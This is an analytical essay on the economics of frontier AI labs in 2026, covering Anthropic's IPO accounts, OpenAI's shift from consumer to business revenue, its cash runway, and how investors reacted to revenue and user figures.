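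OpenAI's spending followed a similar pattern. GPT-5 used less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had, according to Epoch AI, but OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Finding more efficient training methods takes a lot of computing, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab that finds a more efficient method can train the same model for less money or a better model for the same money. Because rivals release better models every few months, it will usually choose the better model.

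Competition also passes savings on to customers. In its July presentation, OpenAI anticipated price cuts in response to Anthropic and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dubach cites a Chinese open-weight model that matches Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests and costs 10 cents per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Sonnet. Few ChatGPT subscribers compare token prices, but they benefit when a lab gives them more for the same fee, as OpenAI did when it added Dots to the $20 plan. If the cost of a subscriber's monthly use falls from $8 to $5 and OpenAI then gives each subscriber 60% more use, its profit stays the same.

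Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) concludes that the labs' customers will have to spend more in total even as the cost of AI falls. The labs' long computing contracts make that extra spending more necessary. If Anthropic found a way to serve all its current customers with half the computing, it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion. It would benefit only if it could sell the spare capacity, use it for research that later paid off, or avoid signing the next contract.

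## Whether frontier labs depend on consumers

Most of the money for the computing Anthropic has ordered will have to come from businesses. This counts against the sceptical argument's second premise, that the revenue that matters comes from consumers.

A lab depends on consumers if it could not keep developing frontier models without them. Consumers' share of revenue, the usual measure of this, can mislead. A lab might get half its revenue from consumers and spend nearly all of that money on answering their messages. Losing them would then shrink the company without making training much harder to pay for. Consumers can also matter for more than their own payments, for instance if people who like a chatbot at home persuade their employers to buy it.

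### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is the main counterexample. EMARKETER forecast that only 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Yet the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, filed on 26 October 2026, shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The operating loss narrowed from $2.1 billion to $693 million, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Operations generated $3.9 billion of cash, after using $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

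Paying employees in shares helps explain how a company can have an operating loss but positive cash flow. The $3.9 billion cash flow figure excludes equipment purchases, so Anthropic may have had less than that left over.

An amended prospectus added the third quarter a week later.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
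| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

The second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The company blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching charitable donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

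The adjusted margin excludes those charges and stock compensation, which together came to about $3.1 billion in the third quarter. Excluding them turned an operating loss into an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion. Stock compensation is a real cost because it dilutes existing shareholders, and staff might demand cash instead if the shares stopped rising. But the adjusted margin includes the cost of training and experiments, so a margin of 15% means that Anthropic's customers paid for its research as well as their own use, which OpenAI's customers are far from doing.

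The headline net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is mostly irrelevant here, because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion through notes that convert into shares worth $10 billion. If the shares triple in value, the notes are worth $30 billion, and the company records the extra $20 billion as a loss even though it has paid no money. Anthropic's loss was so large because investors' valuation of the company had risen so much. Other shareholders bear the cost, since their stakes shrink when the lenders convert the notes into shares. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already, so Anthropic shouldn't have to repay them in cash.

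### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue can be divided by type of payment, which is the closest thing to a split between businesses and consumers. In the first nine months of 2026, customers who pay by use supplied $26.3 billion (79%) and subscriptions supplied $6.9 billion (21%), according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Subscriptions include seats that companies buy for their staff, while some individuals pay for extra use on top of their plan. Consumers probably supply well under a fifth of revenue. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses supplied 80%.

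Anthropic could probably do without consumers. Its adjusted profit over the nine months was about $4.1 billion. If every subscriber had left, it would have lost $6.9 billion of revenue but saved the cost of serving them. If that cost was more than $2.8 billion, or about 40% of what subscribers paid, Anthropic would still have made an adjusted profit.

Anthropic's revenue is fairly concentrated among large customers. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and together they supplied 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of roughly $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over nine months but only 21% in the third quarter, and none accounted for more than a tenth. Not all the large customers are companies, since Anthropic's description of them includes "prosumers",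 individuals who use Claude for professional work (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

Anthropic's revenue looks larger relative to OpenAI's because of how it counts sales through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which make up nearly half the total. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of marketing costs, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). This difference can't explain Anthropic's lead, because the cloud companies would have to keep more than four-fifths of what they sold for Anthropic to bring its third-quarter revenue down to OpenAI's $10 billion.

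Nolan also reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found breaking its usage rules. Stricter enforcement would put that revenue, around $2 billion over nine months, at risk.

### How OpenAI's revenue shifted towards businesses

In July 2025 OpenAI depended on consumers for most of its revenue. Epoch AI multiplied ChatGPT's 35 million subscribers by $20 a month to get $8.4 billion a year, which was 70% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $12 billion. The true share was probably higher, because some subscribers paid $200 a month.

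| Period | Consumers' share of OpenAI's revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | At least 70% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Start of 2026 | About 60% | OpenAI's finance chief |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 62% | Calculated from third-quarter growth |
| Mid-August 2026 | Less than half | OpenAI's finance chief |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About half | OpenAI's finance chief |

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told shareholders in August that business sales had overtaken consumer sales, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). OpenAI had expected the two to be equal only by the end of the year. In November Friar described them as about equal, so her August statement may have referred to an unusually strong month.

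OpenAI's business sales doubled between the second and third quarters, 孙 reports, while its consumer revenue rose by 20%. If each came to $5 billion in the third quarter, businesses had paid $2.5 billion in the second and consumers $4.2 billion. The total, $6.7 billion, matches OpenAI's reported revenue for the second quarter. On these figures, consumers still supplied more than three-fifths of revenue in the second quarter, but businesses supplied three-quarters of the growth in the third.

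Reports disagree about OpenAI's revenue growth in July. IT之家 reports that consumer revenue rose by 20% and business revenue by 32%, while 杨, in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, gives 20% as the growth in OpenAI's total revenue. 杨's version is easier to believe, because consumer revenue grew by only 20% over the entire quarter. If consumer and business revenue were about equal in June, total growth of 20% and business growth of 32% imply that consumer revenue rose by about 8% in July.

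Consumers provide half of OpenAI's revenue but a much smaller share of its research money. By the estimate in the previous section, OpenAI keeps at least $44 a year from each subscriber after paying for inference, including inference for free users. For 100 million subscribers, that comes to $4.4 billion, about a tenth of the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026. Without consumers, OpenAI would be much smaller but would need only slightly more outside funding.

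OpenAI's plans now depend mainly on businesses. If consumers kept paying at today's rate of about $25 billion a year, businesses would have to provide $80 billion of the $105 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects in 2027, more than three times what they pay now. Friar says the growth so far has come from coding and security products and from agents for companies, and that sales to small and medium-sized businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined, according to 杨.

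Some of what OpenAI and Anthropic call consumer revenue is effectively business revenue. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* points out that both individuals and companies pay for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. OpenAI includes its own programming tool, Codex, in a $20 ChatGPT plan. A freelance programmer on such a plan counts as a consumer, but is much less likely to cancel than someone who subscribed to make pictures.

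### Labs that can pay from other profits

Google and Meta don't need chatbots to pay for themselves yet, because they can fund them with profits from other products, which economists call cross-subsidy. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of $100 billion in 2024, more than twice the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026, and Meta made $62 billion.

Google and Meta pay for Gemini and Meta AI with profits from advertisers, who want to reach consumers on search and social media. In that sense, both companies depend on consumers more than Anthropic does, and chatbots could take those consumers away. If a tenth of Google's searches moved to chatbots without advertisements, Google would lose up to $26.5 billion a year. The loss would probably be smaller, because people are most likely to ask chatbots for facts and explanations, and few advertisers pay to appear beside those searches.

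A chatbot can therefore be worth running at a loss. Suppose Gemini loses $10 billion a year, and Google keeps half of each dollar of advertising revenue as profit. Protecting $20 billion of that revenue a year, less than 8% of the total, would cover the loss. OpenAI has no older business to protect, so it can't justify a loss in this way.

Google's search profits only partly protect frontier development from changes in consumer demand. If people tire of chatbots, those profits are safe and Google can easily afford to go on training models, but it has less reason to. If chatbots replace search, Google has a strong reason to spend more on models while its search profits start to shrink.

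Meta is probably in less danger of losing its audience, because people go to Instagram for their friends and for entertainment. If the browsing study by Blank and colleagues is right, a chatbot may even leave them more time for Instagram. Meta also uses AI to choose which posts and ads people see, so part of its spending would pay off even if nobody used its assistant. But shareholders' support for this spending has limits. When Meta's shares fell in spring 2026 after it raised its spending plans, Kantrowitz noted that Apple, which had not made a comparable investment in models, avoided a similar fall.

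Google also earns money from business demand for AI, whichever chatbot people prefer. Its cloud division grew by 63% in the year to early 2026, compared with 40% for Microsoft's and 28% for Amazon's. Google sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of the company, so it benefits even when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini.

### What consumers contribute besides their payments

People often use chatbots for work before their employers provide them. In Epoch AI's 2025 poll, 36% of Americans who had used AI in the past week had used it to help with work, but only 18% said they had access to a chatbot through their job. Epoch AI concludes that many workers use chatbots on their own initiative, through free or personal accounts.

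That is likely, but the poll can't show how much. Another 18% weren't sure whether their employer provided a chatbot. If all of them had one, as many people would have access as used AI for work, and there might be no unofficial use. But some people with access may not have used it for work, which would make unofficial use more common than the difference between 36% and 18% suggests. The kind of job made surprisingly little difference. About 35% of office workers used AI for work, compared with 26% of manual workers who didn't deal with customers.

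A company whose staff already use ChatGPT needs less training and persuasion before it buys accounts for them. But Anthropic, which had no large consumer audience, sold more to businesses than OpenAI did, so consumer use can't be the only way to win business customers. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said that OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's success how valuable it is to sell through several cloud companies. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had prevented it from doing so. OpenAI expects such sales to help a great deal in 2027. Friar seems to think that selling through Amazon can increase business sales in a way that having a billion ChatGPT users can't.

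Consumers also supply training data. OpenAI can train its models on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, but it trains on business customers' conversations only if they agree. Labs can learn from these conversations which answers people accept and where a model misunderstands them. The data probably helps more with ordinary conversation than with the long programming tasks that bring in much of the labs' business revenue. It does not seem decisive, since Claude has far fewer consumer users than ChatGPT but is not well behind it.

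Advertising is the strongest reason to think OpenAI will need consumers more in future. Business customers won't replace the $100 billion a year that it hopes to earn from advertisers by 2030, and advertisers will pay only while consumers keep using its products. Advertising brings in $3 billion a year, so OpenAI is still hoping for this revenue more than depending on it. When Anthropic filed its draft prospectus, the EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott said that investors would soon show whether they thought AI was "a consumer story or an enterprise story". OpenAI is selling shares in a company that serves both markets.

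### Chat revenue as a bridge to more capable AI

The labs also argue, in answer to sceptics, that the goal of their spending was always to build AI that can do far more than today's models. On this view, revenue from chat and coding only has to help keep the labs going until they build it.

Anthropic has told investors that profit isn't its only aim. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company's charter requires it to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of advanced AI. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan in this prospectus as "closing the loop", meaning the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

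The simplest form of the argument is an expected-value calculation. Suppose investors put in $200 billion for a 20% chance of earning $2 trillion. On average they get back $400 billion, so the investment is worthwhile even though it will probably fail. If the chance is 5%, they get back $100 billion on average, and the investment isn't worthwhile. Nobody can observe that probability, and a large enough payoff would justify almost any spending, so the argument is only useful if it leads to predictions that people can check along the way.

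One prediction is that AI will speed up the labs' own research. Rijo reports that Anthropic, citing internal estimates in its amended prospectus, said it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. The definition comes from its safety policy, and meeting it brings extra safety requirements, so Anthropic has some reason not to announce it lightly. Outsiders could test the claim by tracking whether the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls faster than before. If AI did most of the research and that cost fell no faster, the argument would be much weaker.

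Better models should also bring in more money. Demand for newer models helped OpenAI's revenue grow by nearly 50% in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Revenue stalled after GPT-6.2 came out, but the evidence covers only two months and the model was poorly received.

The most convincing evidence would be large sales for work that earlier models couldn't do, such as finding new drugs. Sacra reports that Anthropic doesn't yet disclose any commercially significant revenue from scientific research. It also describes a search through biological data in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours and helped to identify an enzyme system. At $50 per million tokens, the output price of Claude Fable 5.1, a customer would have paid at most $10,500 for the search. A discovery may be worth far more than that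 to a drug company, but a lab that charges by the token receives very little of that extra value.

Labs could charge for results instead, or develop drugs themselves. But if several labs reach the same level of ability within months of each other, competition will push the price down, much as it does for chatbots. Investors could then earn disappointing returns even if more capable AI transforms the economy.

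Labs also need enough money to last until better AI arrives. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Because its operations also bring in cash, Anthropic can wait some years, provided it can meet its computing commitments. OpenAI, by contrast, has to raise money while it waits.

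### Whether business demand could level off too

Relying on businesses instead of consumers doesn't help the labs much if business demand weakens too. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The amount of revenue it added also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. If revenue follows a logistic curve, the amount added each quarter starts to shrink halfway to the ceiling, so a pessimist might conclude that Anthropic had already reached half its potential revenue.

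The two labs' combined revenue tells a different story.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined | Added since previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About $5.7 billion | $10.5 billion | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion | $8.7 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic together added more revenue in the third quarter than in the second, and less than $1 billion of the increase came from OpenAI's consumers. Anthropic was probably losing business to OpenAI rather than running out of customers. Mowshowitz similarly attributes Anthropic's slowdown to people disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and expected growth to pick up again. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the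 end of October, which is still fast growth but doesn't look like a recovery.

Falling prices could also limit revenue even as use grows. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, only about a tenth of what it gained from higher use. But that proportion will rise if growth slows and rivals keep cutting prices.

Existing customers can't keep increasing their spending at this rate. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which by the usual definition means that customers it had a year earlier now spend nine times as much. PitchBook had guessed between 140% and 170%. Another ninefold increase would take Anthropic's annual revenue from $80 billion to $720 billion, more than JPMorgan thinks the entire industry needs.

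Business customers may also be less committed than they seem. PitchBook prefers them to consumers because businesses are bound by contracts, while consumers stay from habit. But most of Anthropic's revenue varies with use, and at the end of September its customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than they had spent in the previous three months. Sacra describes how Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built one of its own models on a Chinese open-weight model.

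Business revenue is likely to rise and fall more sharply than consumer subscription revenue. A company that finds a cheaper model can redirect millions of dollars within weeks, whereas a consumer who loses interest stops paying $20 a month. A company can also double its spending within weeks by handing more work to agents, without hiring anyone.

How far it can rise depends on whether businesses find other uses as valuable as coding. There are perhaps 30 million professional programmers worldwide. If their employers spent an average of $500 a month on AI for each of them, coding would bring in $180 billion a year. That would support one or two frontier labs, but it is just over a quarter of JPMorgan's $650 billion figure. Most of the rest would have to come from AI for lawyers, accountants, scientists and other office workers, whose employers have only begun to find out what it is worth to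 them.

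## How investors respond to user numbers

OpenAI's revenue from customers doesn't yet cover the cost of its research, so it depends on investors. The last premise of the sceptical argument is that investors will provide money only while the number of users grows. If so, free users who never click on an advertisement still help OpenAI raise money, and a plateau in user numbers would put its funding at risk even if revenue held up.

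### The loop between users and funding

The premise is that user growth and investment reinforce each other. When a chatbot gains users faster than expected, investors forecast more revenue from subscriptions and advertising. A higher forecast makes the company worth more, so it raises more money for the same stake. It spends the money on better models and on answering free users' messages, and both bring in more users.

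Suppose investors expect a lab to have 2 billion users in 2030, each bringing in $50 a year, and value the lab at ten times that revenue. The lab is then worth $1 trillion, and selling 5% of it raises $50 billion. If investors lower their forecast to 1.5 billion users, the lab is worth $750 billion and the same 5% raises $37.5 billion. With less to spend, the lab may train a smaller model or allow fewer free messages. Some users then leave for a rival, and investors lower the forecast again.

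The loop can reverse while the number of users is still rising. An audience of 1.2 billion that grows by 20% a year will reach about 2.5 billion in four years. At 10% a year it will reach less than 1.8 billion, nearly 30% fewer. Investors who value a lab on its expected audience in 2030 may therefore cut its valuation sharply after one slow year.

A lower valuation also makes each dollar more expensive to raise. If a lab worth V issues new shares to raise F, the buyers own this fraction of the company:

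F / (V + F)

Raising $100 billion costs the existing owners about 7% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but 20% at $400 billion.

In practice, these links are weaker. Another 100 million free users in a poor country may add more to a lab's costs than to its revenue. More money doesn't reliably produce a popular model either. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, but several early testers disliked GPT-6.2 that autumn. A lab can also slow the reverse loop by spending less, for example by allowing fewer free messages. It then loses some users who cost money to serve, and some of those who stay will subscribe.

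### How long OpenAI's money would last

Whichever way the loop is turning, a lab can carry on as long as this holds in every period:

cash in hand + new funding ≥ cash burn

A company's runway is how long its cash will last without new funding, calculated by dividing the cash by the yearly burn. A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, the money would last 2.9 years, until the autumn of 2029. If OpenAI burns $90 billion next year and $180 billion the year after, the money would last about 1.2 years.

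OpenAI could burn $90 billion in 2027 if its revenue stopped growing. Its forecast that it will burn $40 billion that year is based on revenue of $105 billion. If revenue stayed at today's annualized $50 billion, the company would be $55 billion short. Answering fewer requests might save about $22 billion of that, at this year's projected inference cost of 40 cents per dollar of revenue, which would bring burn to about $73 billion. But if OpenAI had already committed to paying for the computing, it would save much less, and burn could reach $95 billion.

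| Cash burn | How long $130 billion lasts |
|---|---|
| $45 billion a year | 2.9 years |
| $40 billion in 2027, then $64 billion a year (OpenAI's forecasts) | 2.4 years |
| $73 billion a year | 1.8 years |
| $95 billion a year | 1.4 years |
| $90 billion, then $180 billion | 1.2 years |

The second row combines forecasts that OpenAI made months apart. In July it expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $85 billion it now expects to burn in 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030.

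OpenAI may not be able to spend all of the $130 billion. After the March round, it expected to burn about $41 billion more by the end of the year, which would leave about $80 billion of the money it had just raised. The rest of the $130 billion must be older cash, borrowing, money from this autumn's fundraising or non-cash assets. If only $80 billion is available, it will last 1.8 years at the current burn rate, and less than a year if that rate doubles.

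OpenAI also has to raise money well before it runs out, because investors can demand much better terms from a company with only a few months of cash left. Still, the $20 billion it is now trying to raise would pay for little more than five months at the 2026 rate. Failing to raise it wouldn't stop the company's research next year, but it would be a bad sign for later fundraising, since OpenAI's own forecast implies that it needs about $100 billion by 2030 on top of the $130 billion.

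### Three bad days for AI shares

OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so investors' response to its figures shows up most quickly in the share prices of companies that sell to it or own part of it. This year those prices have fallen after at least three press reports about OpenAI.

#### April: missed goals

In the last week of April 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its goals for both users and revenue. Kantrowitz wrote on 1 May that the market "erupted" over the disappointing revenue and then settled down, while the possibility that consumer use had plateaued got almost no attention. That suggests investors cared more about revenue, but because both misses were reported together, we can't tell how investors would have reacted to either alone.

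Meta's shares fell 8.5% on 30 April, but this is a poor measure of how investors reacted to OpenAI. Meta had just raised its own spending plans, and investors were also responding to results from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

#### October: $70 billion becomes $50 billion

In August and September the press widely reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $68 billion or $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors it was approaching $50 billion.

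The $20 billion difference between OpenAI's two annualized revenue figures comes from how sales through cloud partners are counted, not from lost sales, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure counted those sales in full, as Anthropic does, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. The lower figure includes only OpenAI's own share of some of those sales, but the company receives the same money either way.

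The lower figure fits OpenAI's results better. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion annualized, and a company growing that fast would end the quarter at a rate well above its quarterly average.

Shares fell anyway, and the Nasdaq index of mostly technology companies had its worst day since mid-August, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. Only nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced 1.2 billion weekly users after two months of unusually fast growth. If investors had mainly followed user numbers, they should have been optimistic. Some had probably taken $70 billion to be OpenAI's ordinary revenue, so the correction was news to them. Others may have begun to doubt the company's other figures.

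#### December: two months without growth

On 4 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter, so the target must have been a little over $60 billion.

OpenAI calculates its annualized figure by combining revenue from active subscriptions with projected customer usage over a year, according to Landymore. People inside the company blamed the stall on customers not spending more, and a shortage of new users doesn't seem to have been their main concern.

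The table compares that Friday with 8 October. The December figures for the two indexes come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and those for Oracle, CoreWeave and Nvidia come from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. The December figures for AMD and Broadcom, which both design AI chips, are mid-afternoon prices from The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

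| | 8 October | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.3% | −2.4% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −1.5% |
| CoreWeave | −8% | −12.2% |
| Oracle | −5.5% | −9.5% |
| Nvidia | −2.9% | −7.8% |
| AMD | −4% | −8% |
| Broadcom | −4% | −7.8% |

Shares in CoreWeave and Oracle fell the most on both days. CoreWeave buys AI chips and rents out access to them, and Oracle signed a $300 billion data-centre deal with OpenAI in 2025. Both companies need customers who can keep paying for years, and a lab's revenue is a better guide to that than its user count.

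Several other things happened around 4 December. The day before, senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about advanced chips that ended up in China. On Friday the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. The government also announced that the United States had lost 6,000 jobs in November, whereas economists had expected a gain of about 90,000.

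The jobs figures can't have caused much of the fall, because most American shares outside technology rose. Nvidia's own troubles mattered more. Its shares fell 2.7 times as far as on 8 October, whereas CoreWeave's and Oracle's fell 1.5 and 1.7 times as far. If Nvidia's shares had fallen by a similar multiple to those two, they would have lost between 4% and 5%. By this rough estimate, the hearing and the late accounts lowered them by about three more percentage points.

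The clearest evidence that OpenAI's revenue mattered is the fall in SoftBank's shares in Tokyo. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, were up 15% in early trading on Friday but closed down 7%, a fall of 19% from the earlier price. The Korea Times attributes this partly to the report on OpenAI. Huang's hearing ended before the Tokyo market opened, and the American jobs figures came out after it closed, so neither easily explains such a sudden reversal.

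Anthropic's shares fell little, if at all. Reports range from a 1% loss during the afternoon to a 4.1% gain for the day. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted by Kiplinger, thought the stall at OpenAI challenged the belief that demand for AI grows exponentially. But he thought customers were probably switching to other suppliers rather than buying less. The three main American share indexes still ended the week higher.

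### Users or revenue

This autumn, two labs with similar revenue but very different audiences sought money from investors within weeks of each other, which allows a rare comparison.

In September OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026). *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to commit the rest. OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing from this year to the first half of 2027.

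Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, according to CBS News, and closed just above $97. That was 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By 4 December the shares were trading at around $120, 45% above the offer price.

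The next table compares these prices with users and revenue. The user numbers are Sensor Tower's estimates for May, which use the same method for both companies. The revenue numbers are the September figure for OpenAI that includes partners' sales in full, and Sacra's estimate for Anthropic at the end of October.

| | OpenAI, price sought | Anthropic, offer price | Anthropic, 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
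| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion | About $2.2 trillion |
| Monthly users | 1.1 billion | 245 million | 245 million |
| Valuation per user | $1,100 | $6,100 | $8,900 |
| Annualized revenue | $70 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| Valuation per dollar of revenue | $18 | $19 | $27 |

At the offer price, buyers of Anthropic's shares paid more than five times as much per user as OpenAI was asking, but almost the same per dollar of revenue, as one would expect if investors follow revenue. By December they were paying 50% more per dollar of revenue for Anthropic, so they also consider other factors. Anthropic loses far less money, and its revenue was probably still growing while OpenAI's was flat.

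The gap may be wider than the table shows, because $1.25 trillion is only what OpenAI hopes to get. Kitson reports that some analysts think it will have to accept less unless markets improve.

#### A difficulty with the test

ChatGPT's user growth seems to have slowed sharply or stopped after September, at about the same time as OpenAI's revenue growth. An investor who cares about user growth rather than total users would also have lost enthusiasm this autumn. The comparison therefore shows that a huge audience isn't enough to attract investment, and that a lab can attract a great deal of investment without one. It doesn't rule out that faster user growth would have helped OpenAI.

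October's fall in share prices is better evidence on that point because it followed a jump in users. But it is evidence from a single day, and the people who trade Oracle's shares may not be the ones deciding whether to invest in OpenAI.

OpenAI, at least, still thinks user numbers impress investors. When it answered its critics in December, it cited its weekly users and subscribers. It also said its annualized revenue had grown by 70% in the third quarter and its number of business customers had doubled.

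#### Other reasons for OpenAI's trouble

Part of OpenAI's difficulty may be its price. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March, and even the reduced target is 47% higher. Weekly users have grown by a third since February, and quarterly revenue rose from about $5.7 billion to $10 billion between the first and third quarters. An investor could think well of the company and still prefer to wait for a lower price, especially with a listing planned for 2027.

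AI shares were also falling generally, amid worries about spending and about tighter regulation after the Democrats won control of Congress. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that one investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble". A general slump would make fundraising harder for any company, but Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares during this one.

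Anthropic's listing may have hurt OpenAI. Funds that want a certain amount of their money in frontier AI could now buy shares in a company with published accounts, and sell them whenever they liked. Anyone who invests in OpenAI's round will probably have to wait at least until OpenAI lists before they can sell. An investor in both companies called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing.

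Investors' trust in the company also matters. Investors complained that they could not see enough of OpenAI's accounts and that its annualized figures were ambiguous. The change from $70 billion to $50 billion probably reduced their trust further, even though it had an innocent explanation. Some were annoyed that the company presented its lower valuation as an advantage to them. One adviser to wealthy people said that none of their clients wanted to take part.

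OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from operations in the third quarter, more than Anthropic has lost from operations in its whole history. Investors can reasonably pay less for a dollar of OpenAI's revenue than for a dollar of Anthropic's, because OpenAI spends more to earn it.

Anthropic's share price should also be read with some caution. The company had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion but settled for $1.5 trillion, so part of the 45% gain only made up for a low starting price. It also sold a stake of only about 5%, so a few enthusiastic buyers can push the price up, and the price may fall when employees and early investors are free to sell.

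In the week Anthropic listed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Anthropic's first weeks of trading support that, but OpenAI's own funding round doesn't, unless Altman meant only shares that people can easily resell.

### Money that depends less on user growth

Some companies finance frontier labs for reasons that have little to do with chatbot users. The most important of these companies sell chips and computing.

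#### Suppliers who invest in their customers

In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in instalments as OpenAI built data centres with Nvidia chips. The companies never completed that deal, and in February 2026 they replaced it with a $30 billion investment. That covers eight months of OpenAI's cash burn at this year's rate. The $70 billion difference would have covered another year and a half.

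Investing in a customer can cost a supplier much less than the amount invested. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect paid $3 billion for $10 billion worth of the lab's shares. This is a good deal if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. But if another customer would have paid the same price in cash, the shares have cost the chipmaker the full $10 billion. Supplier finance is therefore most attractive when demand for chips is weak, which is also when a lab's shares are likely to lose value.

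Such deals also make it harder to judge how healthy the market is. In the example, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but none of that money came from consumers or businesses that use AI. Nvidia's sales can grow this way for a time even if the public has lost interest in chatbots, but not indefinitely, because Nvidia would end up owning more and more of a company that earned too little.

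#### Cloud companies

Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells it computing, and Amazon and Google have similar arrangements with Anthropic. All three companies can fund these investments from large existing profits, and they also earn money when businesses use the labs' models through their clouds. That business revenue would still give them a reason to invest if fewer consumers used ChatGPT.

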